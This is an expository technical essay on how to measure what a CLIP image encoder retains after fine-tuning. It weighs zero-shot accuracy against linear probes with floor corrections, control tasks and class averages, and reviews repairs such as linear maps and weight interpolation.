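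Small differences between such scores deserve little weight. Fu and colleagues list unmodified CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, as 88.4% in their main comparison and 92.9% in a few-shot comparison. This 4.5-point difference changes the ten-dataset average by almost half a point, about the gap between some of the leading methods.

Luo and colleagues also apply the metric to LLaVA, which answers in words. Over a sequence of six tasks, KeepLoRA's Transfer score was 28.4, whereas unmodified LLaVA averages 34.8 on the five later tasks that the score covers. A linear probe on the image encoder could not have measured this loss, because it would not test whether the whole model still answers correctly.

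### Retention after ordinary fine-tuning

Xia's experiments apply the same standard to a single round of fine-tuning. The image encoder trained through a separate linear classifier, so the frozen text embeddings came in only at the test. For each target dataset and method, Xia picked the learning rate with the best validation accuracy and averaged three runs:

| Target dataset | Method | Target accuracy | Retention on CIFAR-100 | Retention on Food-101 |
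|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| Pet breeds | Full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Traffic signs | Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% |

Unmodified CLIP scored 61.33% on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, its accuracy fell to about 25% with full fine-tuning and 53% with LoRA. For a user who needs to name everyday objects, full fine-tuning's two-point advantage on satellite images would not make up for its larger loss on CIFAR-100.

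Retention also varies widely between held-out datasets. The fully fine-tuned EuroSAT models lost more than half their accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only about a sixth on images of food, so a developer who tested only on food would have thought the damage was modest.

The learning rates in the table differ between the methods, and on EuroSAT LoRA's was ten times as high. An earlier study, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026), used the same four rates and five random seeds for both methods. After training on EuroSAT, average CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 60.22% to 11.28% with full fine-tuning and to 45.13% with LoRA. Equal rates do not guarantee equal changes to the model, however. At the lowest rate, LoRA reached only 19.13% accuracy on the pet breeds, and it would naturally forget little when it had learned so little. On EuroSAT,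 though, LoRA averaged 96.59% accuracy on the target images, so underfitting cannot explain most of its advantage there.

Xia also looked for a warning sign that requires no labels. The most accurate one was CKA, the measure of how similarly two encoders arrange the same images. Let the rows of X be the images' features in the pretrained encoder and the rows of Y their features in the fine-tuned one, after subtracting the average feature vector from each set. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of inner products between every pair of images, and

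CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables. It equals 1 when the pattern of inner products is the same in both encoders, apart from overall scale.

Xia computed CKA on unlabelled target images. After the first of six epochs, its rank correlation with CIFAR-100 retention was already 0.96. Testing the models at that point on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images gave a correlation of 0.967, so a developer could use CKA to rank the runs almost as well without held-out labels. However, the data weren't sufficient to show that CKA was better than embedding drift, a simpler measure of how far each image's embedding moved.

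The study trained linear probes only on the target datasets, not on held-out ones. Its results therefore cannot distinguish drift, in which the features match the text less well but the classes stay separable, from erasure, in which the classes become harder to tell apart with any readout. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of encoder on EuroSAT, and their results suggest some of both. Zero-shot and probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 both fell, with zero-shot accuracy losing about two and a half times as many points. Xia recovered much of the lost accuracy by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, but this changes both the features and their match with the text, so the recovery does not distinguish drift from erasure either.

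The distinction between drift and erasure matters less to an advocate of zero-shot accuracy, because both leave the user with a model that no longer recognises the classes by name.

### Biased scores and poor prompts

The main objection is that zero-shot accuracy can collapse for reasons that have little to do with how well the model can distinguish classes. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, on half the classes in sets of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Accuracy on the other half fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. Adding one constant to the scores of all the classes left out of fine-tuning raised it to 47.6%, twice the original. The model had become better at telling these classes apart but almost never predicted them.

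Zero-shot accuracy can also recover surprisingly fast. When Zheng and colleagues ran ZSCL without the weight penalty, training on handwritten digits cut accuracy on car models from 51.7% to 24.4%. Training on the next dataset, pet breeds, raised it to 39.0%, although the model had still not trained on any car labels. The model may have relearned part of the match between images and text through distillation from the original CLIP, which continued throughout. Even so, the features for cars had probably not deteriorated as much as the first drop suggested.

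The wording of the class descriptions is another source of error. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) tested a vision-language model on three datasets, covering food, birds and flowers, with two sets of prompts. Replacing the inherited prompts with standard "photo"-type prompts raised average accuracy from 3.26% to 42.11%. The image encoder was the same in both tests, so a linear probe's accuracy would not have changed.

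The bias toward trained classes that Mai and colleagues describe cannot explain the losses on MTIL or in Xia's experiments. Mai and colleagues' model had to choose among trained and absent classes together, so this bias led to errors. On MTIL, Zheng and colleagues restrict the model's choices to classes from the image's own dataset. Xia's test likewise uses only the CIFAR-100 class names. Adding the same constant to every available class's score would not change which class scores highest. Biases between the held-out classes remain possible, such as the class bonuses that Sato and colleagues produced by shifting the embeddings, but correcting those takes more than one constant.

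Where a uniform bias does occur, an advocate of zero-shot accuracy can accept a correction that needs no labels for the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the constant from the training data alone. In their CLIP experiments, the first raised accuracy on absent classes from 39.1% to 48.2% and overall accuracy from 62.8% to 66.8%. The second raised accuracy on absent classes to 67.8% but overcorrected, and overall accuracy fell to 57.4%. A user without labels for the absent classes could have obtained the first improvement, so it seems fair to count it as retained capability. The same reasoning excludes the larger gains from a constant chosen on the test data, because that user could not find the constant.

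A bias against absent classes may also damage the features when the classifier is frozen. Mai and colleagues suggest that a trainable classifier can lower the scores of absent classes by changing its weights, whereas a frozen one forces the features to change. On images of everyday objects in several visual styles, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with its classifier frozen reduced the accuracy of class averages on absent classes from 73.7% to 69.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%. Those classifiers came from labelled images, but the same pressure would apply to an encoder trained against fixed text embeddings.

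Prompts are easier to control, since researchers can use the same ones before and after fine-tuning and average over several wordings. Xia repeated the comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA with an ensemble of seven prompts, and LoRA still retained more. This check tested only which method retained more, so a better prompt might still reduce the measured loss.

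## The case that linear probes overstate what is retained

A linear probe is trained on labels after fine-tuning, so its accuracy depends on those labels as well as on the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. When a probe does well, the features may already have encoded the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its labels.

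On this view, the 89.7% that a probe scored on RESISC45 after fine-tuning partly reflects what a classifier can learn from 18,900 labelled scenes.

### What the labels can add

When there are few training images, a linear probe's accuracy on them doesn't show what the features retain. Suppose there are D + 1 images whose D-dimensional feature vectors are in general position, which here means that no flat surface of D − 1 dimensions contains them all. Adding a 1 to the end of each vector, to allow for the probe's constant term, and stacking the vectors as rows gives an invertible square matrix M. For any list of desired scores y, the weights and constant M⁻¹y then produce exactly those scores. If the desired scores for each class are +1 on its own images and −1 on the rest, the probe gets 100% on its training images, even if their labels are random.

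In CLIP's 512-dimensional shared space, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 513 images, or about 11 for each of RESISC45's 45 classes. The full training set is 37 times as large, so perfect separation is no longer guaranteed. More importantly, researchers score the probe on test images, where memorising the training labels doesn't help.

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell images that a model was meant to have forgotten from images it was meant to keep. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance, when the forgotten images were a random 5% or 10% of the data, but was often above 80% when they were a whole class. A linear probe can therefore do little with arbitrary labels, because it can't separate images by a distinction that the features don't support.

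A linear probe can use an encoder's features to make distinctions the encoder never learned. Edges, colours and textures help separate most kinds of object, and even an untrained network responds to them. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained probes on several layers of a network with random weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 47.3% to 57.8%, while guessing would give 10%. They also trained networks on crops and distortions of a single photograph. The best probe on one of these networks reached 33.4% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 50.5% for a network trained on all of ImageNet with labels.

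Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, did without photographs altogether. They trained encoders on images from simple random processes, such as overlapping coloured shapes and the output of untrained image generators, and then trained a linear classifier on real photographs:

| What the encoder was trained on | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes |
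|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 4.36% | 10.84% |
| Four kinds of generated image | 40.06% | 60.66% |
| ImageNet photographs, without labels | 67.50% | 86.12% |

The encoder in the middle row was trained on no photographs, yet a classifier trained on its features with plenty of labels reached 40% accuracy on a thousand classes. If a fine-tuned CLIP model scored 40% on the same test, that would be weak evidence that it had retained information about the classes.

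### A class the model never learned

Research on machine unlearning offers a cleaner test. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. To judge these methods, researchers train a second model from scratch without that data. When the data is an entire class, the second model cannot have retained it, so any accuracy a probe gets on that class must have another explanation.

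Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 with airplanes as the missing class. The retrained model never classified an airplane correctly, since it had not learned to give that answer. They froze its features and trained a linear classifier on all ten classes, including airplanes. This probe recognised 45.14% of airplanes, compared with 98.20% for a probe on the original model.

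The retrained model had some relevant prior training. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 models from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class but does have rockets, buses and trains. Features learned from those classes could help with airplanes. CLIP's pretraining also included related images, in far greater variety.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found even higher probe accuracy for classes left out of training. When one CIFAR-10 class was left out, the probe scored 77.35% on that class. They attribute this largely to the transferability of deep features, which is usually considered one of their main advantages.

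### Measuring from a floor

A probe score therefore needs a floor, meaning the accuracy that the same probe reaches on an encoder that has not learned the classes. Let A₀ be probe accuracy before fine-tuning, A₁ the accuracy afterwards and F the floor. The corrected retention is

(A₁ − F) / (A₀ − F)

Suppose a probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% after fine-tuning, and a probe on an unrelated encoder scores 60% with the same labels. The loss is 5 of the original 90 points, or 6%. But only the 30 points above the unrelated encoder's score can be credited to the original encoder, and losing 5 of those is a 17% loss.

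The same correction changes how one reads the probe scores of the unlearned models that Yong and colleagues tested. All four methods below had brought the model's own accuracy on airplanes to zero. The last column applies the formula, with the retrained model as the floor:

| Model | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | 100% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 83.38% | 72% |
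| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 74.68% | 56% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 70.24% | 47% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 46.02% | 2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.14% | 0% |

After accounting for the floor, a linear probe can detect almost nothing of the model's knowledge of airplanes after SCRUB, although the raw score could suggest that nearly half of it remained. Yong and colleagues found that SCRUB's features still differed from those of retrained models in other ways, so a score at the floor does not prove complete erasure. The other three methods' scores remain high after this correction, which is good evidence that features can keep class information that a model's output no longer shows.

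On RESISC45, probe accuracy fell by 2.16 points from 91.86%. That would be 7% of the accuracy above the floor if the floor were 60%, and 18% if it were 80%. Zero-shot accuracy fell by at least 28% in relative terms. Correcting for the floor can therefore narrow the gap between the two relative losses considerably, but the floor would have to be above 84% for the probe's loss to match even that minimum.

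The choice of floor is the weak point of this method. Both CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18, yet one gave a floor of 45% and the other 77%. The class left out, the starting weights and the training of the probe could all have contributed. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, which may have lowered its score. Researchers who want to correct a probe score should measure the floor with their own probe and data, since a published figure may be far off.

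Yu and colleagues measure forgetting as the unlearned model's probe accuracy minus the retrained model's. They call absolute probe scores "uninformative" because the retrained models also scored between 54% and 83% across six datasets, on a test where the probe only had to tell the forgotten class from the rest. On chest X-rays, one unlearning method reduced the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but a probe still scored 94.7%. A probe on the retrained model scored 79.2%, so the difference, 15.4 points before rounding, indicates what the unlearned model had kept.

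A corrected score becomes unstable when the floor is close to the original accuracy. If the unrelated encoder in the invented example scored 84%, the same 5-point fall would be a corrected loss of 83%, and a one-point error in any of the measurements would change that figure greatly. Yu and colleagues leave MNIST out of their probe comparison because every method, including retraining, scored above 97%.

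CLIP also has no obvious encoder to use as the floor. The exact counterpart of the retrained models would be a second CLIP, pretrained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs with every aerial scene removed and then fine-tuned on EuroSAT in the same way. A network with random weights needs no training, but it sets a low floor because it lacks the ordinary visual features that any trained encoder has. A network trained from scratch on EuroSAT would at least show how much of the RESISC45 score could come from training on EuroSAT alone.

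### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tried to measure the probe's own contribution more directly by giving it a task that the features should not help with. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses a language model's features for a word to assign it one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

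On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. These results favour linear probes over more powerful ones, because the network was much better at memorising but barely better at the real task. Still, the linear probe's 71.2% on random tags shows that it memorised a lot too.

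Selectivity was also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for a comparable network with untrained weights (20.6), although linear probes scored almost the same on both, at 96.6% and 96.3% respectively. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught the layer almost nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang infer from the selectivity gap that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

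Control tasks are harder to design for images than for text, because a word like "stadium" recurs in the test set but a particular picture of a stadium does not. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels of whole datasets and trained probes on the visual features of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy was 10.4% on a set of common objects and 4.7% on dog breeds, which the paper presents as support for its probes. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that applies to new images, so its test accuracy should be low with almost any encoder. The check can catch a faulty procedure, but it does not show how well a probe could learn the real classes from generic features, which is what the floor measures.

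Language researchers have also criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects that random tags may create a fairly trivial task that is unlike natural language and best solved by memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would suggest that it was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

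### Fewer labels

A simpler precaution is to train the probe on less data. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. For part-of-speech tagging, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. It significantly lowered accuracy on a harder task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on. They also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained and untrained networks had almost the same tagging accuracy until the researchers reduced the probe's training data. The trained networks then did significantly better.

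For CLIP, this suggests testing the original and fine-tuned encoders with, say, one, four, 16 and 400 labelled images per class. If the fine-tuned encoder were much less accurate than the original at four images but equally accurate at 400, the extra labels would have made up for damage to its features. If it matched the original throughout, the case for trusting the probe would be much stronger. Scores from a handful of images depend heavily on which images are chosen, so the test needs many repeated draws.

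Other researchers have turned this idea into a general measure. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) treats a probe's expected loss as a function of the number of labelled examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the features, so a probe that needs many examples to do well gets a worse score.

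### Class averages

Another check is the class-average readout that Onda and colleagues used. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest average and has no weights to train. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses both a linear probe and a version of this readout with only a few images of the forgotten class.

Gao and colleagues applied both readouts to their original models and to models retrained without certain classes. All the accuracies below are for the missing classes, on which the retrained models' own output scored 0%:

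| Dataset and number of missing classes | Probe, original | Probe, retrained | Class averages, original | Class averages, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.02% | 77.35% | 93.99% | 47.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.00% | 67.33% | 93.92% | 37.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.00% | 85.20% | 75.00% | 70.40% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.90% | 60.94% | 75.68% | 43.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.80% | 46.40% | 60.00% | 71.20% |
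| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.08% | 30.36% | 65.00% | 44.30% |

On CIFAR-10 with one class missing, linear probes and class averages are equally accurate on the original model, but class averages are 30 points less accurate on a model that didn't learn the class. They therefore distinguish much better between the two models. The same is true in the other CIFAR rows, but the order reverses on Tiny-ImageNet, so class averages are not always the stricter test.

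In two rows, a retrained model beat the original on a class it had never learned. Each result covers a single class with few test images, and a classifier can score well on one class by assigning too many images to it. Checking accuracy on the remaining classes helps catch this. In the first row, for instance, the probe on the retrained model scored 90.49% on the nine classes the model had learned, while the model's own output scored 94.74%.

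Classifying images by their nearest class average can also understate what an encoder has kept. Suppose fine-tuning stretches the features tenfold along a direction unrelated to the classes. With only a few images per class, the averages differ along that direction by chance, and the stretch magnifies those differences. A linear probe with enough data can learn to give that direction little weight. A fall in class-average accuracy may therefore come from a stretch that leaves the classes just as separable.

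In the bird experiments by Onda and colleagues, the accuracy of classifying held-out species by class averages fell only 2.5 points, so trained probes aren't the only evidence that features were retained. The result would still benefit from a baseline showing how well a model could score without retained features, because fine-tuning on 200 kinds of bird could itself produce features that separate other birds.

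### Forgetting relative to what was learned

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, apply the idea of a floor to continual learning and dispute the claim by Davari and colleagues that little forgetting occurs in a network's features. They don't dispute that a new probe recovers much of the accuracy lost at the output, but they argue that the probe could already do fairly well before the network learned the task, so most of the accuracy it recovers didn't come from learning that task.

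They define relative forgetting as

(accuracy just after learning the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy just before)

This is the corrected loss from earlier, with the encoder just before the task as its floor. If a probe scored 70% before the task, 83% after it and 71% at the end (invented numbers again), it would have lost only 12 of its 83 points, but 12 of the 13 points that the task had added.

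Hess and colleagues trained a network from random weights on 19 tasks in turn, each with five classes from MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For the sixth task, forgetting in absolute terms was much worse at the output than in the features. But as a share of what the task had added, forgetting was about equal in the two and nearly complete. The same was true of later tasks. The features seemed to forget much less than the output, in relative terms, only for the first few tasks.

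To find out why, they trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Such a network has nothing to retain from the omitted task, so its probe accuracy gives a direct floor for that task at every later stage. For each of the first nine tasks, learning the task raised the full network's probe accuracy to between 11.9 and 23.4 points above this floor. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, and the measurement errors were too large to tell whether any real difference remained. The network could therefore also learn from the other tasks the information that its features seemed to retain from the early ones.

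The finding does not apply directly to CLIP. Hess and colleagues trained their network on a far smaller and narrower set of images than CLIP's. CLIP's pretraining also resembles the first task in a sequence, for which relative forgetting in the features was smallest. They attribute this exception to later tasks teaching the shared information again, but that explanation applies to only some of CLIP's held-out datasets. Fine-tuning on EuroSAT may reteach features useful for other aerial scenes, but it is hard to see how it could teach features for telling car models apart.

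### When a before-and-after comparison is enough

Defenders of the probe can reply that ΔLP, the change in probe accuracy, already cancels out what the probe learns for itself. If the floor is the same before and after fine-tuning, the algebra agrees:

(A₁ − F) − (A₀ − F) = A₁ − A₀

So the floor does not affect ΔLP when it is reported in points, and a clear fall in probe accuracy remains good evidence of damage. The floor does affect percentages, because the 97.6% of probe accuracy that the encoder kept on RESISC45 includes everything the probe could have learned from an unrelated encoder.

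The cancellation fails when fine-tuning changes the floor, which is the score an encoder without the original knowledge would get. Suppose a probe goes from 90% to 89%, but fine-tuning on similar images raises the floor from 60% to 70%. ΔLP is only −1, yet the part of the score that depends on pretraining has fallen from 30 points to 19. Hess and colleagues saw this kind of improvement. After their network had trained on the 19 tasks, probe accuracy on a twentieth, whose classes it had never trained on, was 24.9 points higher than with random weights. Fine-tuning on EuroSAT could have raised the floor for RESISC45 in the same way, and the 2.16-point loss would then underestimate how much pretrained knowledge was lost.

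Fine-tuning can also lower the probe accuracy that general features alone would give. After one unlearning method was applied, a model's probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was 67.09%, compared with 77.35% for a model that had never learned the class. The method had evidently damaged general features as well as removing the class. Similarly, CLIP's probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell 24 points after fine-tuning on house numbers, and some of that drop may have come from damage to features useful for almost any picture.

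Training a probe on many labels can also hide a real difference between two encoders, as it did with ELMo's second layer and the untrained network. A small ΔLP from a probe trained on 420 images per class may hide a difference in the same way, and a test with few labels could check this.

Whether probe accuracy needs correcting depends on how it will be used. A developer who plans to train a classifier on the fine-tuned encoder should use the uncorrected accuracy, since generic features help with that task as much as features retained from pretraining do. Someone measuring what the encoder retained from pretraining needs to compare the accuracy with the floor, which is the accuracy that generic features alone would give.

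## Whether lost zero-shot accuracy can be restored without relearning the classes

If fine-tuning only moved the image features out of alignment with the text features, a repair that uses no information about the held-out classes should restore much of the lost zero-shot accuracy. Defenders of the linear probe should expect this result. Someone who suspects that the probe learns the classes afresh should expect the repair to fail, or to work about as well on an encoder that never had the knowledge. An advocate of zero-shot accuracy can accept either result, since a user who has to repair a model has already lost something, but how much effort the repair takes still matters.

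Every repair brings in something from outside the fine-tuned encoder, and what its success would prove depends on what that is. Roughly from the least outside information to the most, the options are:

| Repair | What it brings in | Could it separate classes that the encoder has merged? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-centring | The pretrained encoder's average image embedding | No |
| Linear or orthogonal map | The pretrained encoder's embeddings of unlabelled images | No |
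| Weight interpolation | All the pretrained encoder's weights | Yes |
| Retraining the text side | Images paired with text | No |

Weight interpolation is the exception in the last column because it changes the image encoder. The other repairs use the features the fine-tuned encoder produces, so they give the same label to any two images with identical features.

### Re-centring the embeddings

The simplest repair corrects only the average embedding. A researcher runs some unlabelled images through both encoders, subtracts the fine-tuned encoder's average embedding from every new embedding, and adds the pretrained encoder's average. If fine-tuning shifted every image's embedding by the same vector, this reverses the shift exactly. The correction adds a constant to each class's score that is the same for every image, so it can't add any information that distinguishes one image from another.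 A large recovery in accuracy would therefore be strong evidence that the classes were still arranged in the features much as they were before fine-tuning.

Restoring accuracy by moving the average back would not prove that the drift was a plain shift. In the cat and dog example, rotating the images by −20° moved their average from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.897, 0.418). Moving the average back puts the cats at (0.760, 0.572) and the dogs at (0.640, 0.828), and the text classifier gets both right again, with a margin of 0.188 instead of 0.2. With these two classes, the repair would work for any rotation of less than 90°.

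With more classes, a smaller rotation of the images relative to the texts can be enough to cause errors. Suppose eight classes and their texts were equally spaced around a circle. Rotating the images by slightly more than 22.5° would put every image closest to a wrong text, and re-centring would change nothing because the average would already be at the centre.

The image embeddings also have to return to their own average from before fine-tuning, not to the average of the text embeddings. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) closed CLIP's modality gap with a constant shift, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped significantly. Sato and colleagues saw a similar drop when they shifted the embeddings too far.

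Different kinds of image may drift differently, and a single average doesn't capture this. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) introduced a more local correction for classifiers that use stored class averages. It measures how far the current task's images moved during training, then shifts each old class average by a weighted mean of the movements near it. This still treats the drift around each average as a translation. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) shows the weakness in a two-dimensional toy example, where the correction is perfect for translations but wrong when the points also rotate and stretch.

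### A map from the new features to the old

A linear map can undo rotations and stretches as well. Let zᵢ be the pretrained encoder's embedding of unlabelled image i, and zᵢ′ the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the same image. The researcher chooses a matrix M and a vector c to minimise

Σᵢ ‖Mzᵢ′ + c − zᵢ‖²

and then classifies new images by comparing Mz′ + c with the unchanged text embeddings. The score for class k works out as

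tₖ·(Mz′ + c) = (Mᵀtₖ)·z′ + tₖ·c

so the repaired classifier is itself a linear probe on the fine-tuned features. Its weights come from the text embeddings and the map, with no labels, and it can't do better than the best linear probe.

An orthogonal map restricts M to rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between images. In the 512-dimensional shared space, this cuts the free values in M from 262,144 to 130,816. An unrestricted M can also undo stretching, but with 512 images or fewer it could fit even unrelated features exactly. The test therefore has to use images that were not used to fit M.

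Theory links such a map to probe accuracy. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, define the representation discrepancy of a layer as

min_T maxₓ ‖h(x) − T h′(x)‖

where h(x) and h′(x) are the layer's features for image x before and after further training, and T is a linear map. It is the largest error that remains on any image after the best possible linear repair. If it is close to zero, then any linear classifier C that worked on the old features has a counterpart, CT, that works nearly as well on the new ones.

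The converse does not hold, because classes can stay separable even when their images move irregularly. Zero-shot classification also needs a tighter fit than a probe does, because its margins can be as small as those in the snake example.

Kim and colleagues derive an upper limit on the discrepancy. This limit grows as the network learns more tasks, then levels off. The derivation applies to ReLU networks and assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weight matrix into its earlier one, which is always true when the later matrix is square and invertible. It also assumes that the features move in proportion to the number of new tasks. Because the result is only an upper limit, it is consistent with forgetting leveling off but does not show that this happens.

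Their experiments do show something similar. They trained a ResNet on 50 small tasks in sequence, drawn from CIFAR-100 in one experiment and ImageNet in the other, and used a linear probe to measure how much of the first task it forgot. Forgetting grew for roughly ten tasks and then stayed within a narrow range, and the network still held some information about the first task. Forgetting was greater in deeper layers.

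### Maps in small image classifiers

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tested the repair directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on one group of classes and then on another, using CIFAR-10 and part of Tiny-ImageNet. They fitted a probe to the original features of the first group and kept it fixed. After training on the second group, they fitted a linear map from the new features to the old ones and gave the mapped features to the old probe.

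The map restored most of the lost accuracy. With plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network's own accuracy on its first five classes had dropped from 93.30% to 66.94%. Recovery was complete for only one of the four training methods, Learning without Forgetting, and that network's own accuracy had fallen just slightly, from 91.36% to 90.82%. A simple nonlinear map brought no significant gain, which suggests that the map's rigidity does not fully explain the remaining loss.

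In a longer sequence of ten tasks, the map recovered much of the lost accuracy at every stage, but for plain fine-tuning it recovered somewhat less as more tasks followed. Filus and colleagues suggest that stronger forgetting involves more complicated drift or some real erasure.

They also examined visual patterns at a finer level than classes. To make a rough inventory of the patterns in the original features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses features as a long list of mostly inactive units. Many units that had become inactive after the second task became active again once they applied the map. Every pattern they examined could still be detected, although some were much harder to detect than before.

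This is good evidence that old classifiers can fail because features have moved. But Filus and colleagues fitted the map on images of the old classes. Although they used no labels for this step, the old encoder already grouped those images by class, and the map had to reproduce that arrangement, so fitting it was close to training a probe with the old encoder as teacher.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues avoided this by fitting the map only on images of new classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and classified images by the nearest stored class average. By the end of training, the averages from the early tasks were badly out of date. Recomputing them from the old images restored most of the lost accuracy, so the features still separated the early classes.

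Learnable Drift Compensation corrects the stored averages without using the old images. After each task, it uses the current task's images to fit a map from the old features to the new ones, then applies that map to every stored average. On the first three tasks, this improved accuracy by around 38% in a network trained without labels. A plain linear layer worked better than the more complex maps tested.

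Of these experiments, this one is closest to the repair that CLIP would need. The stored averages correspond to the frozen text embeddings, and the map also worked for classes absent from the images used to fit it. However, the networks' training method already limited drift, and class averages lie among the image embeddings, whereas CLIP's text embeddings lie in a separate region. A map that is accurate for images may therefore be unpredictable for texts, so for CLIP it is safer to map the new image embeddings back to the old space and leave the text embeddings unchanged.

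### What a map can prove

Gupta and colleagues found that a rigid map can align even CLIP-type models that different groups trained separately on different data. An orthogonal map with a shift of the mean, fitted on images alone, aligned the two models' text embeddings as well as their image embeddings. Only about 30% of the data was enough to fit the map reliably, and it worked on other datasets without refitting.

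That makes a rotation a plausible form for drift after fine-tuning, but the proof doesn't apply here. It requires the similarities between images and texts to match across the two models, and fine-tuning changes those similarities. When the text encoder is frozen, the text embeddings don't move, so no single rotation can describe the change in both text and image embeddings unless the image embeddings also stayed fixed.

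A successful map would not rule out the third view either, because the map can succeed with encoders that have nothing to retain. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) used image encoders trained only on ImageNet, without any text. They fitted an affine map from each encoder to CLIP's shared space on unlabelled ImageNet images, then classified the mapped features with CLIP's text embeddings. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories of ImageNet object. Most of the encoders beat CLIP at recognising colours.

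These encoders had no image-text match from pretraining, so the map supplied one, using CLIP's embeddings as a guide. The method worked only where the encoders' features already separated the classes. On handwritten digits, most encoders barely beat guessing. *Zoom-shot* (2024), which trains similar maps, also beat CLIP on CIFAR-10 but did worse than CLIP on most datasets with fine-grained classes.

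A map needs a baseline, just as a probe does. The natural baseline is the accuracy that the same kind of map achieves with an unrelated encoder.

### Weight interpolation

Weight interpolation leaves the features alone and goes back to the weights. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the repaired model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced this repair for CLIP and called it WiSE-FT. Averaging the weights works here because the fine-tuned network started from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

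Wortsman and colleagues aimed to keep a fine-tuned model accurate when the images change but the classes stay the same. WiSE-FT beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five altered versions of ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. On six further pairs of datasets, an equal mix improved on the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points under changed conditions and lowered accuracy on the target data by at most 0.3 points. They recommend α = 0.5 unless there is a particular reason to choose another value.

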